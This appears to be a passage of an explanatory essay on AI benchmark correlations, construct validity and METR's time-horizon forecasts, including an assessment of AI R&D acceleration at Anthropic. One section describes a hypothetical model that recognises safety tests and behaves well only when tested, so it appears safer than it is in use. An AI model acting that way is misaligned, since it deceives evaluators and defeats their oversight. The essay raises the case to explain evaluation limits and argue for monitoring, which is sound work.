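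The explanation closest to Spearman's is that models have a general ability they use on every task. But in 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear without a general ability. Suppose there are 100 unrelated, equally important narrow skills, and each benchmark draws on 80 of them at random. Two benchmarks then share 64 skills on average, which gives a correlation of 0.8 (64/80). The scores alone can't show whether they come from one general ability or from many narrow skills that the benchmarks share.

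Model size is a more concrete candidate, because developers choose it and can report it. Suppose that a coding benchmark and a history benchmark correlate at 0.82, and that each correlates at 0.9 with the logarithm of the compute used in training. If compute were the only link between the two benchmarks, they would correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The correlation that remains with compute held fixed is

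(0.82 − 0.9 × 0.9) / √((1 − 0.9²) × (1 − 0.9²)) = 0.01 / 0.19 = 0.05

Among models with the same compute, a model's coding score would then barely help predict its history score, even though the two scores rise together across all models.

In real data, size explains only part of the correlation. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) studied 4,395 models on 19 reasoning and language tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 when Kearns controlled for the number of parameters. But parameter counts don't reflect how much text a model trained on. If parameter counts correlated at only 0.8 with each benchmark in the example above, the same formula would leave a correlation of 0.5 instead of 0.05. So compute may explain some of the remaining 0.48.

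Size and general ability can also both be part of the explanation. A larger model may do better on every task because it has more general ability, so that size affects scores through ability. Holding size fixed therefore tests whether models of equal size differ in general ability, not whether general ability exists.

Training data may also contribute to these correlations. Differences in the quality of the training text or in training methods could raise or lower many of a model's scores at once. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, but whatever they all share cannot explain why some do better than others.

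Developers can also prepare models for the benchmarks themselves. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and trains on the closest matches. A company that does this for every popular benchmark would raise all its scores together, which can create a correlation. Uneven preparation can hide one. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that models ranked quite differently on two mathematics benchmarks, but much more consistently once the researchers gave every model the same kind of preparation for each test.

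### Why related models are not separate cases

A sample of 4,000 models contains far less information than 4,000 independent models would, because many entries on public leaderboards are modified or merged versions of a few base models. A table in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) includes four modified versions of Google's Gemma 2 27B, with accuracies of 46 or 47%. Google's own version scored 45%, so these five results are closer to one independent observation than to five.

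This non-independence also affects comparisons of countries, and the same formula applies. If 4,000 models came from 100 families of 40, and 90% of the variation on each benchmark lay between families, they would give about as much information about the correlation as 123 independent models. That is enough to rule out chance as an explanation for a strong correlation, but not to settle finer questions about the number of factors.

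Model families also have their own strengths. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) looked for questions on which some families did unexpectedly well. The researchers split the models into two halves with different owners and compared the top fifth of such questions in each half. The two lists overlapped by 32 to 39%, versus the 20% expected by chance, so the strengths are real, but their cause is unknown. A correlation across many related models may therefore not hold in an untested family.

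### Do benchmarks measure what their names suggest?

Psychologists say that a test has *construct validity* if it measures what it is meant to measure. To check this, they look at whether tests of the same ability correlate with one another (*convergent validity*) and correlate less with tests of other abilities (*discriminant validity*). For example, if scores on a mathematics benchmark correlate as strongly with history scores as with scores on other mathematics benchmarks, there is little reason to say that the benchmark measures mathematical ability in particular.

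When there is a strong general factor, it is easy to find that tests of the same ability correlate, and hard to find that tests of different abilities don't. Kearns still found some weak correlations between different tasks. Two tasks that both involve looking up the properties of listed objects correlated at 0.93, while a task about sports and one about deciding who is lying correlated at only 0.11. Haznitrama and colleagues interpret the general factor partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. They adapted three psychological tests for language models, hoping to measure more specific abilities. One of them, a visual puzzle, correlated at 0.87 with another benchmark of abstract reasoning and at only 0.09 with the average of standard benchmarks. These are the correlations we would expect if the puzzle measured a specific ability, but the 0.87 comes from six models, and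 its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.20 to 0.99.

Kearns recommends a statistical model in which size influences a few underlying abilities, and those abilities influence the scores, with some measurement error. Kearns tested this approach by leaving out one task at a time and using the estimated abilities to predict the best AI models' scores on that task. The predictions were more accurate than those from earlier methods that treat the main patterns in the scores as abilities.

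Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) reach similar conclusions in *AI Cartography*, using over 4,000 models and six benchmarks. They found a general factor that rises reliably with model size, and they advise researchers to separate it from whatever is specific to each benchmark. In BBH, a benchmark of mixed difficult tasks, they found almost nothing specific that they could link to size or training methods. An instruction-following benchmark did measure something distinct, which depended on how developers had trained the model rather than on its size. They also recommend adjusting for each benchmark's difficulty and widening the margin of error to allow for who submitted a model. The submitter accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores, compared with 4% for the model's architecture.

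Correlations between test scores can show that benchmarks share a factor and that some measure more than that factor, but correlations alone cannot identify the factor. If every developer prepared for the same tests, their scores would converge whether or not the models had the ability the tests are meant to measure. To identify the factor, researchers need other evidence, such as results on new problems that nobody could have prepared for.

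### When a model can recognise a test

Every score is also evidence about real use only if the model behaves the same way there as in the test. This matters most for safety tests, where a model may have reason to behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

Suppose that model A does something harmful in 5% of tasks, whether or not it is in a test. Model B does so in 10% of tasks, but it recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers would record a failure rate of 5% for A and 1% for B, so B would look five times safer although it is twice as dangerous in use. More tests of the same kind would only make the wrong ranking look more certain, because they would all share the same bias.

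The same problem can arise when testers compare a new model with its predecessor. Suppose the new model does harmful things less often in tests but also says more often that it is in a test. It may really behave better, but testers can't conclude that from the lower rate alone. To find out, they would have to vary how realistic the test looks while keeping the task the same, or compare the results with both models' behaviour in ordinary use.

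### What a score correlation can support

Correlated scores are most useful for ranking models of a similar kind on similar tasks when the differences between the models are large. Hardy and colleagues compared the public leaderboard with a ranking by the general factor, after adjusting for who submitted each model and how its developers had trained it. The two rankings correlated at 0.86, and about 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top tenth stayed there, but only one model from its top 1% stayed in the top 1%. Such a ranking can be used to make a shortlist, but it is better to test the shortlisted models directly before choosing one.

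How well one skill predicts an untested one depends on the correlation between them among the models being compared. If two skills correlate at r, knowing one reduces the typical error in predicting the other to √(1 − r²) of its original size. At a correlation of 0.88, the error falls by about half. At 0.48, the average that Kearns found after allowing for model size, it falls by only 12%. A benchmark score can therefore show that a new model will probably beat a much smaller one on an untested task, but it is little help in choosing between two models of the same size.

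The prediction is also less reliable when the new task differs in form. In a memory game that Haznitrama and colleagues adapted, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it was given the boxes only as an image, and 0.99 when the researchers added a text description of the same information. People found it hard to remember which boxes they had opened, whereas the models struggled even with a complete record of their moves. A correlation across text benchmarks would not reveal this kind of weakness.

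Showing that a system is safe in deployment requires much more than a correlation between scores. Safety often depends on rare cases or particular groups of people, which averages can hide, as they did with the chest X-rays. A hospital should test a model on its own patients and report the results separately for different groups. For systems that may recognise when they are being tested, developers also need evidence from monitoring real use, and should limit what the system can do until they have it.

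## How far can trends in AI capability be extrapolated?

Benchmark scores cannot rise above 100%, so they eventually flatten even if models keep improving. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, avoids this ceiling by measuring how long the tasks a model can complete would take a person. It introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and forecasters now extrapolate the trend in its results to predict when AI will handle projects that take people months. Like Moore's law, the trend is a regularity that nobody has derived from anything more basic.

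### From human hours to a time horizon

METR's main suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest about 30 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

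ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

t is the time a task takes a human, and p is the probability that the model succeeds at it. The fitted numbers are h and β, where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right side of the equation is zero and p is 50%, so h is the model's *50% time horizon*.

If h is two hours and β is 0.6, the model succeeds on 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is only 24 minutes, so the choice of success rate greatly affects how capable the model sounds.

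A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of about that length, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

To find the trend, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date. A straight line means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. METR doesn't use release dates to calculate the horizons, so the method doesn't force the points onto a line. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) call the exponential growth "entirely empirical" in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

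### How fast is the line rising?

In the 2025 paper, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The estimated doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months. But the estimate for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimate for models released since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

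Small differences in doubling time make a large difference to yearly growth, which is 2 raised to the number of doublings in a year. A forum post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, puts the recent rate at tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, has a horizon of 5.3 hours, and about five doublings would raise that to the 167 hours in a working month. The last column of the table shows how long five doublings take.

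| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years | Five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (since 2019) | 3.3 times | 11 times | 35 months |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 6.9 times | 48 times | 22 months |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 100 times | 18 months |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 17 times | about 300 times | 15 months |

New models have already provided one test of the original slope. Nine months after the 2025 paper appeared, one of its authors wrote for METR that horizons had grown about sixfold in that time. Doubling every seven months would have given a factor of 2.4. The forecast of continued exponential growth was right, but the predicted rate was too slow.

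On November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the newest test, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update that uses a different set of tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. So the exponential pattern is not just a product of the older tasks.

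### A firm slope and a loose level

The doubling time is much more certain than any single model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed human attempts as evidence that a task is long raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

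If METR's professionals all took twice as long as they should have, this would double every horizon and move the whole trend line up by one doubling without changing its slope. An error of 2.3 times is 1.2 doublings, so it would shift the date of a forecast milestone by about eight months at the original rate, or four at the faster one. An error in the slope matters more, since the forecast dates for a working-month horizon in the table's first and third rows are 17 months apart.

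An error that grows with task length changes the slope. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. If those estimates are too high, and Opus 4.5's true horizon is half the published one, the doubling time from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Opus 4.5 would lengthen only from about five months to six, because the two models are more than six doublings apart. Measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it would lengthen from 3.7 months to 6.4. METR's author likewise defends the long-run slope, but passes on a colleague's warning that errors in the long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

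ErnestScribbler describes a possible bias that can't be tested with the published data. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would seem shorter than they really are, and the true trend would be steeper than the measured one.

The slope is also robust only to different analyses of much the same data. Changing the tasks cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, mainly because it lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

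Nguyen and Fithian also found that for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, the time taken hardly predicts how hard AI finds them. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a small improvement, but needs a much larger one to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, the relation between human time and difficulty is close to a straight line. Their corrected horizons predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did. They see no reason to expect the same relation between time and difficulty to hold for longer tasks.

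*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* takes this worry further, arguing that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. Someone who accepts this can still forecast time horizons in hours, but has less reason to treat a doubled horizon as a doubled ability.

### Where the tasks run out

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks that the model completes and tasks that it fails, and by early 2026 it was running short of the second kind. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

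With few hard tasks left, the choice of statistical method affects the results more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed earlier ones less. An uneven error like this changes the slope of the trend line.

The data also fit several different curves. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares four statistical models that describe the past about equally well but give very different forecasts. One possibility is an S-curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted one to METR's data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* and found that its turning point had already passed, in June 2025. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

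The S-curve's forecast failed almost at once. Growth on a curve of this type starts to slow halfway to the ceiling, which this curve reached in mid-2025. METR had put the leading models of that time at about one and a half to two hours, so the curve should have levelled off at three or four. Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as the paper, and even the low end of its interval was five hours. The S-curve's better fit to past data had been little help in forecasting, partly because the curve had an extra parameter and partly because squared errors in hours depend almost entirely on the last few models.

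Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are, rather than make one. Their second model, which is harder to dismiss, multiplies two S-curves, one for what a model learns in basic training and one for the newer training in step-by-step reasoning. They prove that a product of staggered S-curves can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last component levels off. On this account, the trend continues as long as new breakthroughs arrive in time, and the trend line provides no information about whether the next one will.

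More recently, forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher looks at 19 software tasks that should take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The researcher no longer found it plausible that, after ten more months of progress, AI agents would still fail half the time at tasks that take people 24 hours.

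### Do the test tasks resemble work?

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be scored automatically. The people METR times also start each task without knowing the project, as a new contractor would, so an employee who knows it might finish the same work much sooner. METR acknowledges these limits and adds that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

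Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, considers the problems serious enough to make the chart nearly worthless. In the 2025 paper, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the "messier" half of the tasks, those most like real work. Solutions to about a third of the tasks in the largest collection were public, so models may have memorised some of them. METR had around three successful human attempts per task, mostly from people in its own network, and paid them by the hour, which rewards slowness. (It also paid bonuses for speed.)

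Using slow or unrepresentative professionals affects the trend's level rather than its slope. Memorised solutions could change the slope if newer models have seen more of them. METR's best reply is that it found similar exponential trends in other domains, though at very different levels. Witkin answers on Transformer that those benchmarks have the same faults, because many use guessed human times, their tasks are also unrealistic, and AI companies train for all of them. If Witkin is right, the trends agree partly because the benchmarks share a bias, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of benchmarks suggests.

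Companies have begun to publish figures on how AI agents perform in real work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam calculates from these figures that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave task lengths 41 and 33 times as long. Experts who know a project may work up to ten times as fast as METR's professionals, but adjusting for a tenfold difference would still leave the extrapolated lengths three or four times as long as the real ones. Naam also argues that the length of real tasks agents can handle is growing much more slowly than forecast.

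By contrast, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23 to 46% between March and October 2026 on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

A rough calculation suggests how both can be right. If we treat the two groups as three-hour and six-hour tasks and draw METR's kind of curve through each month's two points, the 50% horizon rises from 54 minutes to 2 hours 21 minutes, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 17, because the October curve is flatter. The 80% figures are unreliable, since they come from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those used to draw it, but they are close to Naam's. Agents may be getting better at long tasks much faster than they are becoming dependable on short ones.

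A task's length is also a poor guide to whether an agent can do it. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. In some tasks that depend on judgement, included in METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations that METR's staff did not find useful, and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

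Developers improve models through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for success. This works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. A forecast based on METR's main trend is therefore safest for well-specified software tasks.

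### Why did progress speed up at Anthropic?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus complains that METR's chart does not show what caused the improvements. He suspects that much of the recent gain comes from tools, such as programs that run and check a model's code, rather than from larger models. If so, whether the trend continues depends on how much further such tools can improve performance.

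METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was a direct attempt to find a cause. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave METR access to internal data from August to October 2026. The blogger thezvi quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Scores on Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was that progress had sped up by a factor of about two, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

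METR concluded that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's estimate as about 80%, with wide uncertainty. If progress became 1.9 times as fast, that share would mean AI raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate and other causes supplied the rest. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Compute could still be responsible for much of the progress, but steady growth in compute cannot explain why progress sped up.

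This argument works partly by ruling out other explanations, and some of them remain. METR itself thinks that other causes played a large role in late 2025. It also warns that progress before then may have been unusually slow, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. Naam adds that Anthropic was catching up with its competitors for part of the period. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. AI use, spending and capability all rose together, so their timing cannot separate the effect of AI use on capability from the effect of spending.

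In informal polls, some Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. But METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Outsiders cannot check the most important step because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR discloses the removal and says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's judgement is worth more than a company's own claim, since it saw the data and had about 15 interviews with staff. But the 80% is an expert estimate that readers cannot test against the rival explanations.

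### What the cause would add to a forecast

Someone who knows what drives a trend can work out what happens when the drivers change. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that better algorithms produced 46% of the growth in time horizons and more compute produced the rest. If a shortage of chips halved the growth rate of compute and left progress in algorithms unchanged, the horizon would grow at 73% of its former rate, and its doubling time would rise from 131 days to about 180. The paper's range for the algorithms' share is 31 to 71%, which gives a doubling time between 153 and 200 days. Even this rough knowledge of the drivers allows a forecast that could not be made from the trend line alone. The forecast would be wrong if progress in algorithms itself depends on having more compute for experiments.

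The post on tenfold growth uses a causal argument to predict that the fast rate will end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of spending on compute. If a company spends 1% of its compute on reinforcement learning and multiplies that share by ten each year, the share reaches 100% after two years. From then on, the compute it spends on reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as its total compute.

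The cause of the speed-up matters even more at Anthropic. If it came from catching up with competitors, the next year could bring just one year's worth of progress at the old rate. If AI tools give researchers a fixed boost, the next year would bring 1.9 years' worth. If better models keep speeding up the work of building better models, it would bring more. For illustration, if the speed doubled with every two years' worth of progress, the next year would bring 3.1 years' worth. Calculated progress would become infinite after about 18 months, so the assumption would have to fail before then.

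All three accounts fit a single year of faster progress. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress within 12 months, but it was not confident, having changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the study. thezvi writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people reconsidered their forecasts after the study, and that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved towards earlier dates. These changes are reasonable if the study made the feedback explanation more likely. But the evidence does not justify treating the 1.9 as a new constant or as the first step of a known feedback loop.

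More data could help distinguish between these explanations. If the main cause was catching up, the speed-up should fade now that Anthropic is at the frontier. If it was spending, the speed-up should fade when spending grows more slowly. If it was the use of AI tools in research, other companies should speed up as they adopt similar tools, even without a matching rise in spending. A company could also randomly choose which of its research teams get AI tools. This would show how much the tools speed up a team, though the effect on the whole company could be smaller if all the teams are waiting for the same computers.
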